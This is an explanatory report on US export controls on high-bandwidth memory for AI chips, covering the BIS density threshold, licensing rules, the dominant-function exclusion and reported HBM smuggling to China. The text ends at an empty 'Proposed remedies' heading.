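# US export controls on high-bandwidth memory and AI chips that do without separate memory stacks

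## What high-bandwidth memory does in an AI chip

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is memory that sits in the same package as a processor and supplies it with data very quickly. It consists of several stacked dies (thin pieces of silicon carrying circuits) of DRAM, the ordinary main memory of computers. Almost all the advanced chips that run AI models in data centres contain it. In December 2024 the United States began to restrict exports of HBM to China through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The stated aim was to slow Chinese production of advanced AI chips, which relied on imported HBM.

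Export controls on HBM work only to the extent that chip designers need it. Most do, because of a very old feature of computers.

### Separate memory and the memory wall

Most computers follow the von Neumann design, in which a memory holds data and instructions and a separate unit does the arithmetic. Whatever the arithmetic needs has to cross the connection between the two, which the computer scientist John Backus called the "von Neumann bottleneck" in 1977. Kruger (2008), in slides for the chip conference Hot Chips, describes it as a "tube" between the processor and the memory. Making the processor faster does not let the connection carry more data.

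Wulf and McKee (1995), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, a short note that first appeared as a report in December 1994, worked out where this would lead. They took processors to be getting faster by 80 percent a year and DRAM by 7 percent. Processors already kept recently used data in a cache, a small fast memory of their own, so the average time to fetch a piece of data was

t_avg = p × t_c + (1 − p) × t_m

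where p is the share of requests that the cache can answer, t_c is the time the cache takes and t_m is the time DRAM takes. Even a perfect cache misses the first time a program asks for something, so p never quite reaches 1. As DRAM falls further behind, the second term takes over. Roughly one instruction in five refers to memory, and so once the average fetch takes more than five processor cycles, memory alone sets the speed of the program. For a cache that misses 1 percent of the time, they calculated an average of 1.52 cycles in 2000, 8.25 in 2005 and 98.8 in 2010.

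Wulf and McKee added that their prediction was probably wrong, and for ordinary software the memory wall came later than they expected. HPCwire's *up against the memory wall* (2008) attributes the delay to caches, which grew from kilobytes to megabytes and became more sophisticated. TU Wien's *The Memory Wall Fallacy* says the error was assuming that the cache miss rate would stay fixed.

Caches help much less with large language models. A cache helps when a program soon returns to the same data and that data fits in the cache. A model of tens of gigabytes does not fit in a cache of megabytes, and the processor has to read the model again for roughly every word it produces. Wulf and McKee were concerned with latency, the delay before data arrives, but AI chips are usually limited by bandwidth, the amount of data that arrives per second. Bandwidth has kept falling further behind arithmetic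 speed. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common AI chips, rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

### DRAM and SRAM

Chip designers choose mainly between two kinds of memory. SRAM, used in caches, holds each bit in a small circuit of transistors, usually six. DRAM holds each bit as electric charge in a capacitor, with one transistor to reach it. The DRAM cell is far smaller, so DRAM stores many more bits in the same area and costs much less per bit. But DRAM is slower. A read takes roughly 10 to 100 nanoseconds by Ma and Patterson's estimate, while a small SRAM next to the arithmetic units can respond within a few processor cycles, often about a nanosecond. The charge in a DRAM cell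 also leaks away, so the memory has to keep rewriting it.

SRAM and DRAM are also manufactured differently. SRAM uses the same transistors as the processor's logic, so a factory makes both on one die in one process. DRAM's capacitors need a different process. Ma and Patterson point out that logic made in a DRAM process is slower and draws more power. Companies therefore normally make DRAM and processors on separate dies, often in different countries.

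DRAM is sold and shipped across borders as a separate product, while the SRAM inside a processor always ships as part of that processor. A few companies have built AI chips that rely on large amounts of SRAM, and an export rule on memory shipped by itself does not cover the memory in those chips.

### The parts of an HBM stack

Ordinary DRAM sits on the circuit board some distance from the processor and connects to it through fairly narrow channels. HBM shortens the distance and widens the channels. *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) describes how it is built. The memory maker stacks DRAM dies and links them with through-silicon vias, tiny vertical wires that run through the silicon. A base logic die under the stack handles traffic between the stack and the processor. In a later packaging step, another plant or company sets one or more finished stacks beside the processor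 on an interposer, a flat piece of silicon with very fine wiring. Because the wires are so short and fine, a great many of them fit.

The number of wires explains most of the speed. An HBM3 stack has 1,024 data pins, each carrying up to 6.4 gigabits per second. That makes 6,554 gigabits, or 819 gigabytes (GB), per second. A standard DDR5 module, the DRAM in ordinary servers, delivers about 51 GB per second, a sixteenth as much. Ma and Patterson give these figures for the successive generations:

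| Generation | Year introduced | Data pins per stack | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Most dies per stack | Largest capacity per stack (GiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1,024 | 128 | 4 | 4 |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 307 | 8 | 8 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 461 | 12 | 24 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 819 | 12 | 24 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 1,254 | 16 | 48 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 16 | 64 |

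The first five generations of high-bandwidth memory gained speed by sending data faster through the same number of pins. The HBM4 standard, from the industry body JEDEC, doubles the number of pins instead.

HBM began as a part for video games. The chip designer AMD worked on it with the Korean memory maker SK hynix, and AMD's Fiji graphics chip of 2015 was the first product to use it. Nvidia announced a data-centre chip with HBM, the Tesla P100, in 2016. HBM now makes up about half the production cost of an AI chip, according to Grunewald and Akula. HBM's price per gigabyte rose by about 35 percent between 2023 and 2025, Ma and Patterson find, while the price of ordinary DDR4 memory fell by almost half between 2022 and 2025. A surge in demand then pushed up all memory prices in 2026. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, notes that shortages of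 HBM and of packaging capacity (interposers and stacking) have repeatedly held back the production of AI chips.

### Why bandwidth limits decode

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. A chip runs the model in two stages. In the first, prefill, it processes the user's whole prompt at once. In the second, decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, because each token depends on the tokens before it. *TileLens* (2026), a paper on memory systems for GPUs, explains that in each decode step the chip reads all the model's weights and the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for the text so far, to produce a single token for the user.

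Take a model with 70 billion parameters and store each in 8 bits, which is one byte. The weights fill 70 GB. Suppose the chip's memory supplies 4,800 GB per second, slightly less than six HBM3 stacks can deliver at full speed. For one user, leaving the key-value cache aside, the limit is

4,800 GB per second ÷ 70 GB per token ≈ 69 tokens per second.

The arithmetic needs much less time. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so a token requires about 140 billion operations, and 69 tokens require just under 10 trillion. A processor that can perform 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second would be busy for about half of one percent of the time. Doubling the processor's speed would gain almost nothing, while doubling the bandwidth would raise the limit to 137 tokens per second.

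Real chips fall short of the limit, sometimes by a lot. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports tests of single-user decode on four Nvidia GPUs, using models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The L4 achieved about 81 percent of its peak memory bandwidth of 300 GB per second, while the H100 achieved only 27 percent of its peak of 3,350 GB per second. A chip with ten times the bandwidth therefore does not necessarily produce tokens ten times as fast, though a larger model, such as one with 70 billion parameters, may well use a greater share of fast memory's bandwidth.

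### Many users at once

Companies seldom run a large model for one user at a time. Serving software collects requests into a batch, and the chip reads each weight once and applies it to every user's next token. With ten users, one pass through the 70 GB of weights produces ten tokens.

Each user has a separate key-value cache, so reading the cache is not spread across users in this way. *BOOST* (2026) reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 has 670 GB of weights and needs another 1 GB of cache for each user with 32,000 tokens of context. If each user of the 70-billion-parameter model also needs 1 GB, and the chip has 144 GB of HBM, 74 users fit alongside the weights. Every step then reads the full 144 GB, so the chip manages about 33 steps per second and produces about 2,470 tokens per second in total. Each user gets roughly half the speed that a lone user would, but the chip's total output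 is about 36 times as high as it would be with one user.

Even at that point, the processor in the example is busy only about 17 percent of the time. A larger memory would have room for more users, but each user adds about 0.21 milliseconds of cache reading to every step and only about 0.07 milliseconds of arithmetic on the weights. On these figures, that arithmetic could keep the processor busy for at most about a third of the time, however large the batch. Both the speed and the capacity of HBM therefore limit decode.

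Many recent models, such as DeepSeek R1, use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, or experts. One user's token therefore requires only part of the weights. But different users' tokens go to different experts, so a large batch needs most of the experts.

### Why training is different

During training, the developer already has the text that the model is learning to predict, so the chip can work on thousands of tokens in parallel and use each weight it reads for many operations. Prefill works in much the same way. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) classes training and prefill as compute-bound, meaning that arithmetic speed is the usual limit, and decode with small batches as memory-bound. For Qwen3, a Chinese family of models, *FengHuang* (2025) estimates that decode needs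 about 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill.

Training still needs plenty of memory to hold the weights, a gradient for each weight (the direction in which to adjust it), running averages that guide the adjustments, and intermediate results from the pass through the model. It also needs enough bandwidth to keep the arithmetic units supplied, though slow memory would hinder training less than decode. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited HBM's importance to both training and large-scale inference (running finished models) in justifying the control.

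That loss is becoming more important because reasoning models write out long working before they answer, which multiplies the decode tokens per question. This gives engineers a reason to look for other ways to supply data during decode, including chips with much more SRAM.

### The suppliers and the reach of US rules

SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all HBM. Grunewald and Akula put the three companies' combined share of HBM wafer production at 97 percent, with Chinese producers some years behind. The research firm Counterpoint estimated that SK hynix took 50 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent, according to Jie (2026) in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*. Samsung may since have moved ahead. Kwon (2026) reports in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* that the investment bank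 Bernstein used Korean export statistics to estimate third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix.

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, handles licensing for most American goods with both civilian and military uses. Its Commerce Control List describes sensitive items by their technical properties and gives each entry a code. Entry 3A090 covers advanced chips, and its paragraph c, added in December 2024, covers HBM, defined by its bandwidth relative to its area. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item, destination, recipient and use, and some shipments qualify for an exception, so listing an item does not by itself ban its export. If a licence is required, BIS reviews the application under a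 published policy, which may start from a presumption of approval or denial.

US law would not ordinarily govern a sale by a Korean company to a Chinese one, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extends its authority to such sales through foreign direct product rules. Under *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item can fall under US regulations if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is the product of such technology. For advanced chips, the item must also match an entry such as 3A090, and the seller must know, or have reason to know, that the item is going to a covered country or to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries.

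An HBM stack from a Korean factory can easily meet these conditions because US tools are very common in chip factories. When it set out a related rule on chipmaking equipment, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that every integrated circuit is made using at least one qualifying US tool. If a Korean stack meets the conditions, its maker needs the same permission to ship it to China as Micron would need to ship one from the United States.

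## What the December 2024 rule controls

The control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of a one-line paragraph, 3A090.c, on the Commerce Control List and a technical note. The paragraph covers HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. The note explains how to calculate that figure and addresses a few borderline cases. Both appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a February correction that reprinted all of entry 3A090.

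### The wording of paragraph 3A090.c

The calculation is a single division:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB per second ÷ area in square millimetres

To calculate memory bandwidth density, the exporter divides the memory's bandwidth by its area. For a bare stack, this is the area of the stack. If the stack sits inside a package, the exporter uses the bandwidth of the packaged device and the area of the package. Adding dies to a stack does not increase its area, so it does not lower the density. Memory at exactly 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter falls outside the control.

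The note on memory doesn't specify which bandwidth to use. It refers only to bandwidth in gigabytes per second, whereas for processors BIS requires exporters to use the highest theoretically possible speed. A manufacturer can sell the same stack at several speeds, so the choice could matter for a product close to the threshold.

The control also applies to DRAM that does not follow JEDEC's HBM standards if its memory bandwidth density is above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. Without this provision, a manufacturer could avoid the control by changing the number of pins and giving the product another name.

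The note also keeps HBM under paragraph c when it is permanently attached to a logic chip that serves as its control interface and contains the circuits for sending and receiving signals. Every standard stack has such a chip at the bottom, so without this provision a seller might argue that the stack was a combination of memory and logic. Paragraph c does exclude such combinations if their main function is processing, as in a finished AI chip.

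### Why BIS chose density

BIS gave two reasons for measuring bandwidth divided by area. HBM is built for very high bandwidth, unlike the DRAM in consumer products, so a bandwidth threshold separates the two. Dividing by area keeps the control in force if a chip designer replaces large stacks with more small ones, a change that BIS thought would add little to the cost.

The rule tests bandwidth density, so a manufacturer can't escape it by splitting a stack in two. A stack that delivers 1,000 GB per second from 110 square millimetres has a density of about 9.1 GB per second per square millimetre, and so does each half, which delivers 500 GB per second from 55 square millimetres. If the rule had instead covered any stack faster than 600 GB per second, each half would have escaped the control, and a designer could have put both beside a processor without losing any bandwidth.

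A density limit also sets a minimum area for uncontrolled memory of a given bandwidth. The chip in the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model needed 4,800 GB per second. At a density of 2 GB per second per square millimetre, memory with that bandwidth covers 2,400 square millimetres, a square with sides of about 49 millimetres. Six HBM3 stacks of 110 square millimetres each would provide the same bandwidth in 660 square millimetres. A designer using the uncontrolled memory would also have to run longer fine wiring to connect all of it to the processor.

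Because the rule measures bandwidth against package area, an oversized package might escape control. An HBM3E stack delivers 1,254 GB per second, so in a package of 627 square millimetres, about 25 millimetres on a side, it would score exactly 2 GB per second per square millimetre and fall outside the literal terms of paragraph c. Such a package would be awkward to use, because it would need more than a thousand fast data connections to the outside, or the buyer would have to open it and recover the stack. The note does not require a package to be a sensible size for its contents, although BIS could treat an oversized one as an attempt at evasion.

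The test does not include capacity, although BIS justified the control by the need for both capacity and bandwidth. Paragraph c therefore does not cover a very large but slower memory, even though capacity limits how many users a chip can serve at once.

### HBM and other DRAM against the threshold

According to BIS, every HBM stack in production in December 2024 exceeded the threshold. Readers can check this using the bandwidths that Ma and Patterson give for each generation. The table assumes a stack of 10 by 11 millimetres. Real stacks differ somewhat in size, so the last column gives the area below which each product would exceed a density of 2.

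For comparison, the table includes two other kinds of DRAM: GDDR7, which is used in graphics cards, and LPDDR5X, a low-power memory used in phones and laptops. The calculation assumes a GDDR7 chip with 32 data pins at 32 gigabits per second each, an LPDDR5X package with 64 data pins at about 8.5 gigabits per second each, and a 12 by 14 millimetre package for both.

| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Assumed area (mm²) | Density (GB/s per mm²) | Exceeds 2 if area is below (mm²) |
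|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 307 | 110 | 2.8 | 154 |
| HBM2E | 461 | 110 | 4.2 | 231 |
| HBM3 | 819 | 110 | 7.4 | 410 |
| HBM3E | 1,254 | 110 | 11.4 | 627 |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 110 | 18.6 | 1,024 |
| GDDR7 | 128 | 168 | 0.8 | 64 |
| LPDDR5X | 68 | 168 | 0.4 | 34 |

The results for the newer generations do not depend on the assumed size. An HBM4 stack could be nine times the assumed size and still exceed the threshold. GDDR7 and LPDDR5X are far below the threshold and would stay below it even in packages half the assumed size. BIS therefore left a wide gap between the memory it wanted to control and the memory in consumer products.

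One exception to the licence requirement is open only to HBM with a bandwidth density below 3.3 GB per second per square millimetre. HBM2E and later generations are too fast to qualify, but HBM2 is close to the limit. At 307 GB per second, an HBM2 stack qualifies if its area is more than about 93 square millimetres. A stack of 92 square millimetres would have a density of 3.34 and not qualify. If the manufacturer ran that stack at 2 gigabits per pin instead of 2.4, its bandwidth would drop to 256 GB per second and its density to 2.8, so its eligibility could depend on which bandwidth figure is used.

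### Who needs a licence

The December 2024 rule requires a licence to send controlled HBM to Macau or to any country in Country Group D:5. Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, among them China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong. A transfer within one of these countries also needs a licence if it changes the end user or the end use. For example, a foreign company with a packaging plant in China would need a licence to transfer HBM from the plant to a Chinese customer.

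For shipments elsewhere, BIS requires a licence if the seller knows that the HBM is destined for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. Without this provision, a Chinese company could buy through a foreign subsidiary.

The following table applies these rules to stand-alone HBM that is subject to US jurisdiction and does not qualify for an exception.

| Recipient | Licence required? | Starting point of BIS's review |
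|---|---|---|
| Chinese company in China | Yes | Denial |
| Plant in China owned by a South Korean company | Yes | Approval |
| Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes, if the seller knows of the ownership | Denial |
| German company in Germany | No | None |

An applicant can still get approval under a presumption of denial, but has to overcome that presumption. Foreign-owned plants get a presumption of approval because the control was meant to hinder Chinese chip companies, and South Korean and American firms also manufacture and package chips in China.

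The HBM requirement covers fewer destinations than the one BIS then applied to advanced processors. Processors also needed licences for many countries in groups D:1 and D:4, while HBM could go to those countries without one unless they were also in D:5 or another restriction applied. This leaves some room for diversion, since a distributor in a third country can buy HBM legally and then re-export it illegally. A seller who knows this will happen is already in breach, but BIS does not review the first sale.

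The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but BIS gave exporters until 31 December to comply with the HBM provisions, so buyers had four more weeks to add to their stocks.

### License Exception HBM

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* sets the conditions under which some HBM can go to China without an individual licence. The exception exists because companies from the United States and allied countries send HBM to packaging plants in China, and because some chips below the thresholds for advanced processors also use HBM.

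The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or a close partner country (Country Group A:5), and its ultimate parent cannot be in Macau or a D:5 country. The memory must have a density below 3.3. The company that designed the finished chip must buy the HBM directly, and the exporter must ship it straight to the packaging site. Distributors and other middlemen cannot take part, except freight or customs agents hired by the packaging site. The exception does not cover packaging at any facility in China that produces advanced chips.

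If an American or allied company owns the packaging site, the site confirms in writing that it packaged the memory and sent it to the designer. Any other site has to return the finished chips to the exporter, who counts the HBM units inside them before passing the chips on to the designer. In both cases the finished chips must stay below the processor thresholds in entry 3A090, unless the site is American or allied and a separate temporary licence permits the work.

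Suppose an exporter sends 10,000 stacks to a Chinese packaging company and the returned chips contain 9,850, a shortfall of 1.5 percent. Because the discrepancy is more than 1 percent, the exporter must stop shipments to that designer and packaging site until it has an explanation. If it finds none, it must report to BIS within 60 days of noticing the discrepancy. An exporter could lose 1 percent of its stacks on every order without triggering these requirements, though 1 percent of a modest trade in old memory would not supply many AI chips.

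The exception does not require the designer to be from the United States or an allied country. A Chinese designer not subject to other restrictions could apparently use it to obtain HBM2 for a less powerful chip. In practice, the 3.3 threshold limits the exception by excluding the memory that current AI chips use.

A temporary general licence also allows some HBM shipments. BIS added the HBM part to give supply chains time to adjust, and set it to expire on 31 December 2026. Because some consumer electronics contain HBM, memory shipped under this licence can go anywhere once a manufacturer has built it into an ordinary product. If the product is a controlled advanced-computing item, its final use must be outside China and the other restricted countries, and its user must not be a company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.

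### Controls on making HBM

China could respond to the loss of imports by making its own HBM, so in the same rule BIS also required licences for software and technology used to develop or produce HBM above the threshold. A company therefore cannot avoid paragraph c by exporting the designs instead.

BIS also widened its definition of an advanced DRAM factory. American rules restrict the supply of equipment and parts to such factories in China. The old definition set a limit of 18 nanometres on half-pitch, a measure of how finely a factory can draw repeated lines. A factory could pack far more memory into each square millimetre without crossing that limit, by stacking dies or designing a more compact cell. BIS replaced the half-pitch limit, and DRAM now counts as advanced if either one memory cell takes up less than 0.0019 square micrometres or the chip or stack holds more than 0.288 gigabits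 per square millimetre.

An HBM3 stack with 24 GiB of memory on 110 square millimetres holds about 1.9 gigabits per square millimetre, more than six times the limit. BIS based this limit on capacity, which is not a criterion in paragraph c. The factory test can therefore apply to low-bandwidth stacked DRAM, even though the HBM control would not cover the finished stack.

New equipment controls cover machines used to make the vertical wires that join the dies. One applies to machines that etch the holes for these wires, if the holes are at least ten times as deep as they are wide and the machine meets set standards for speed and evenness. Another applies to machines that remove silicon from the back of a wafer to expose the wires. These controls make it harder for a factory to expand, but they do not stop it from using machines it already owns.

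### Changes since 2024

The February 2025 text of paragraph c kept the original threshold and note. BIS has since changed other parts of the export controls several times, mainly to address processors. One 2026 amendment in the Federal Register only postponed a deadline for chip designers from April to the end of the year.

A more important change came in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of denial for some finished chips exported from the United States to China. Applications for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 now receive case-by-case review if the exporter meets certain conditions. But the December 2024 rule had excluded HBM from the paragraph of the regulations to which BIS attached this policy, so stand-alone stacks stayed under the presumption of denial.

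As a result, a Chinese company may be able to obtain HBM inside an American processor even though BIS would normally refuse it the same memory on its own. This fits the control's original aim, because a finished H200 gives a Chinese company computing power, whereas a separate stack would help Chinese firms build and sell a competing chip.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which requires a licence for advanced chips going to data centres outside China that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The requirement leaves out HBM, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The exclusion makes sense because a data centre buys finished chips and has no use for HBM on its own.

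The same rule adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. These requirements are in the paragraph that excluded HBM in 2024, so they probably do not cover separate memory stacks. None of the four main changes that Morrison Foerster lists alters the threshold of 2.

### What the control assumes about AI hardware

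Paragraph c suits the AI chips that dominated the market in 2024. It assumes four things: that memory is exported as a separate product, that this memory is DRAM, that its bandwidth can be measured at the edge of a stack or package, and that serious AI chips need such memory. All four assumptions were reasonable for a chip such as the H200, but one or more can fail for a different design.

BIS said its concern was HBM "exported as a stand-alone commodity", and it considered the controls on finished products sufficient once a manufacturer had built the memory into something else. Chinese AI chips relied on imported HBM at the time, so the government could act on customs declarations and sales contracts. SRAM always ships inside its processor, so it has no separate declarations or contracts. If a Chinese factory makes the processor, no memory has to cross the border.

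Measuring bandwidth also depends on memory being a distinct object. An HBM stack has a known number of data pins and a clear outline, so its bandwidth and area are both simple to calculate. A processor may instead have SRAM in hundreds of small blocks next to its arithmetic units. An engineer could add up the bandwidth of all the blocks, but there would be no memory package area to put into the formula.

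Bandwidth density is also hard to apply to chips that do arithmetic inside a memory array, because much of their data never leaves the array. A hypothetical DRAM package of 100 square millimetres might send 150 GB per second to the outside while circuits inside it read the memory at 1,500 GB per second. Measured at its external connections, its density is 1.5 GB per second per square millimetre, which is below the threshold. Counting the internal traffic would give 15. The note refers to the bandwidth "of the packaged device", which most naturally means what the device delivers to other chips. BIS explained why it divided bandwidth by area but not why it measured bandwidth at the external connections, perhaps because there was no other sensible choice for ordinary HBM.

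BIS described HBM as "found in almost all advanced computing ICs destined for advanced AI data centers". The arithmetic of decode supports BIS's argument that fast processors need fast memory, but it shows only that they need bandwidth. A processor that gets its data quickly enough from another source does not need HBM. Few companies sold such processors in 2024, so BIS lost little by treating bandwidth and HBM as the same thing. How long that remains true depends on the cost and performance of the alternatives.

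The assumption also appears elsewhere in entry 3A090. Under BIS's February 2025 text, from 2027 a chip without HBM could contain more transistors than one with HBM before the factory had to presume it was an advanced processor. BIS thus treated the absence of HBM as a sign that a chip was less likely to be a powerful AI processor.

### High-bandwidth flash and the word "includes"

The assumption that the memory is DRAM is less clear, because the text never quite makes it a condition. Under the technical note, HBM "includes" DRAM chips above the threshold, but the note does not limit HBM to DRAM, and paragraph c refers only to high-bandwidth memory.

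The uncertainty could matter for high-bandwidth flash, a proposed memory that stacks flash dies much as HBM stacks DRAM. Flash, the memory in solid-state drives and phones, keeps its contents without power and holds far more data than DRAM in the same space. Ma and Patterson suggest that high-bandwidth flash could offer ten times the capacity of HBM at similar bandwidth. It would respond slowly and wear out under constant writing, so it could not replace HBM for everything. But the weights of a finished model rarely change, and a chip reads them in a predictable order, so flash could hold the weights while a smaller amount of DRAM held the key-value cache.

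If high-bandwidth flash matched HBM's speed in a similar area, it would easily exceed the threshold. For an area of 110 square millimetres, any bandwidth above 220 GB per second exceeds it. Whether an exporter needed a licence under paragraph c would then depend on whether flash can count as "high bandwidth memory".

There is a good case that the rule can cover stacked flash memory. The word "includes" usually introduces examples rather than a complete list. BIS also said that compliance with the JEDEC standards does not matter, which suggests that it cared more about what a memory can do than what it is called. A stack of flash that feeds weights to an AI processor at the speed of HBM would serve the purpose that BIS wanted to restrict.

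The narrower reading also has support. To engineers, HBM means stacked DRAM, and an exporter could fairly expect a technical regulation to use the term in its technical sense. On this reading, "includes" only adds DRAM that departs from the JEDEC standards. BIS could also have named flash if it meant to cover it, since its definition of advanced chips, which it revised in the same rule, has separate criteria for logic, DRAM and NAND, the usual type of flash. And if paragraph c covered every kind of memory above the threshold, it would also apply to a stack of SRAM sold alone, which BIS never mentioned when explaining the control.

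The narrower reading seems somewhat more natural, but the wording does not settle it. An exporter could ask BIS to classify a product before shipping it. BIS could also remove the doubt by naming flash in the note, although the control would still apply only to memory shipped as a separate part.

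## When memory and logic are joined in one package

The technical note to paragraph 3A090.c excludes a package containing both HBM and a logic chip from the HBM control if the package's "dominant function" is processing. BIS then assesses the processor under paragraphs a and b of the same entry. Nvidia's H200 contains six stacks of HBM3E, but it falls under entry 3A090 because of how fast it computes.

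By contrast, a stack whose only logic is the interface die at the bottom stays under paragraph c. For a package between these two cases, the exporter has to decide what it is mainly for. That was easy for most products in 2024, but it is harder for a package with a lot of HBM and a weak processor, and for newer designs that put arithmetic circuits in the memory or place the memory on top of the processor.

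### BIS's case for the exclusion

A Chinese firm building its own AI chips cannot use HBM that is packaged with another company's processor unless it removes the memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore relied on the rules for the finished product, whether that is an advanced processor or "another commodity".

BIS also referred exporters to its general interpretation on parts of machinery, in section 770.2 of the regulations. Under that interpretation, an exporter classifies an assembled machine as a whole and needs no separate licence for its parts. If HBM instead kept its own classification inside every product, the maker of a network router with one stack of HBM would need the same licence as a memory dealer.

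This reasoning assumes that the memory stays in the package and that paragraphs a and b cover any package that could do much harm.

### How a package can fall outside the control

BIS rates processors mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip with a TPP below 1,600 falls outside paragraphs a and b. If such a chip shares a package with HBM and the package's dominant function is processing, the package also falls outside paragraph c.

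A package made in South Korea that matches no paragraph of entry 3A090 can also fall outside the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. In that case, US law does not govern the sale unless another rule applies.

Other rules apply in some cases. A supplier may need a licence to sell to a company on the Entity List, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) list of foreign organisations that it considers a security concern. In October 2023 BIS added 13 Chinese organisations that develop advanced chips, and for them the licence requirement extends to certain foreign-made goods. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) also describes a rule on end use. It covers any item under US jurisdiction, whether or not the item is on the control list, if the exporter knows that it will help develop or produce chips at a Chinese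 plant that makes advanced ones. These rules depend on who the customer is or what the exporter knows, and anyone who wants to divert memory will try to hide the customer's identity and the intended use.

Under License Exception HBM, an exporter may have to account for stacks of old HBM2 to within 1 percent, but nobody has to count stacks of much faster HBM3E in a package that falls outside entry 3A090.

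Some of these packages are genuine AI products. Eight HBM3E stacks deliver about 10,000 GB per second. During decode for one user with one-byte weights, a processor performs only two operations per byte read, so about 20 trillion operations per second are enough to keep up with the memory. At 8 bits per operation, that is a TPP of about 160, a tenth of the lowest threshold. A designer could therefore combine a lot of HBM with an uncontrolled processor and get a chip that is useful for running language models, though much less suitable for training them.

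### What "dominant function" could mean

Entry 3A090 does not define "dominant function", and BIS's explanation of paragraph c repeats the phrase without giving an example. The 2023 FAQs predate the test. A company that needs certainty can ask BIS for an advisory opinion, but other exporters must rely on the ordinary meaning of the words.

The table compares four ways of judging the dominant function, as applied to an ordinary AI chip and to a package that combines HBM with a processor the buyer has no real use for.

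| Basis for judging | Ordinary AI chip | HBM with a token processor |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon area | Memory | Memory |
| Production cost | About even | Memory |
| What the package does when it runs | Processing | Processing |
| Why the buyer wants it | Processing | Memory |

Silicon area cannot be the right basis for deciding whether a package counts as memory. An AI chip with six stacks of 12 dies, at 110 square millimetres per die, contains 7,920 square millimetres of DRAM, while the largest processor dies measure roughly 800. Every AI chip would count as memory, so the exclusion would never apply. Cost is not much better, since HBM makes up about half the production cost of an AI chip.

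"Function" is probably most naturally read as what the package does when it runs. An H200 takes in data and returns results, and other chips cannot use its HBM. But the same is true of a package that pairs HBM with a minimal processor, so this reading exempts the most memory from the HBM control.

Only the buyer's purpose correctly distinguishes the two packages. But an exporter may not know that purpose, and an item's "function" does not usually mean the buyer's reasons for buying it.

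BIS could also use section 770.2 to treat a sham package as a shipment of HBM. The section covers built-in parts only if they are normal and usual components of the machine or were not built in to evade a licence requirement. The note to paragraph c does not repeat this condition, though, and a supplier would argue that the note should prevail because it is more specific.

### Diversion since 2024

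Smugglers have used the exclusion to move HBM to China. In February 2026, Grunewald and Akula reported that the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis considered the problem contained, because the revenues of the companies involved had returned to normal. Grunewald and Akula were less confident, because foreign HBM was far better and far more plentiful than Chinese HBM, so the incentive to smuggle it remained.

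Their doubts seem to have been justified. In November 2026, The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* reported that the practice had "begun to catch on". SemiAnalysis may still have been right about the companies it examined. Revenue figures can show that particular suppliers have stopped, but not whether others have replaced them.

Prices suggest a strong motive. In *"삼성·SK HBM, 중국서 4000달러에 거래"…미국 수출통제 뚫은 밀수 시장*, 한승곤 (2026) reports that a dealer told The Information that an HBM3E stack now costs about $4,000 in China, up from a few hundred dollars a year earlier. At that price, the six to eight stacks in a typical AI chip cost $24,000 to $32,000. This is one dealer's account, and memory prices rose everywhere in 2026, but the size of the increase suggests that smuggled supply has fallen well short of demand. The controls appear to have made HBM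 scarce and expensive in China without stopping the supply entirely.

Much of the demand comes from customers of Huawei, the Chinese company that designs the Ascend AI chips. According to 한승곤, Huawei has told some customers that its Ascend 960DT will use a substantial share of Samsung and SK hynix memory, and has asked some buyers to find the memory themselves. It is unclear how many stacks reach China inside finished packages.

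### Proposed remedies

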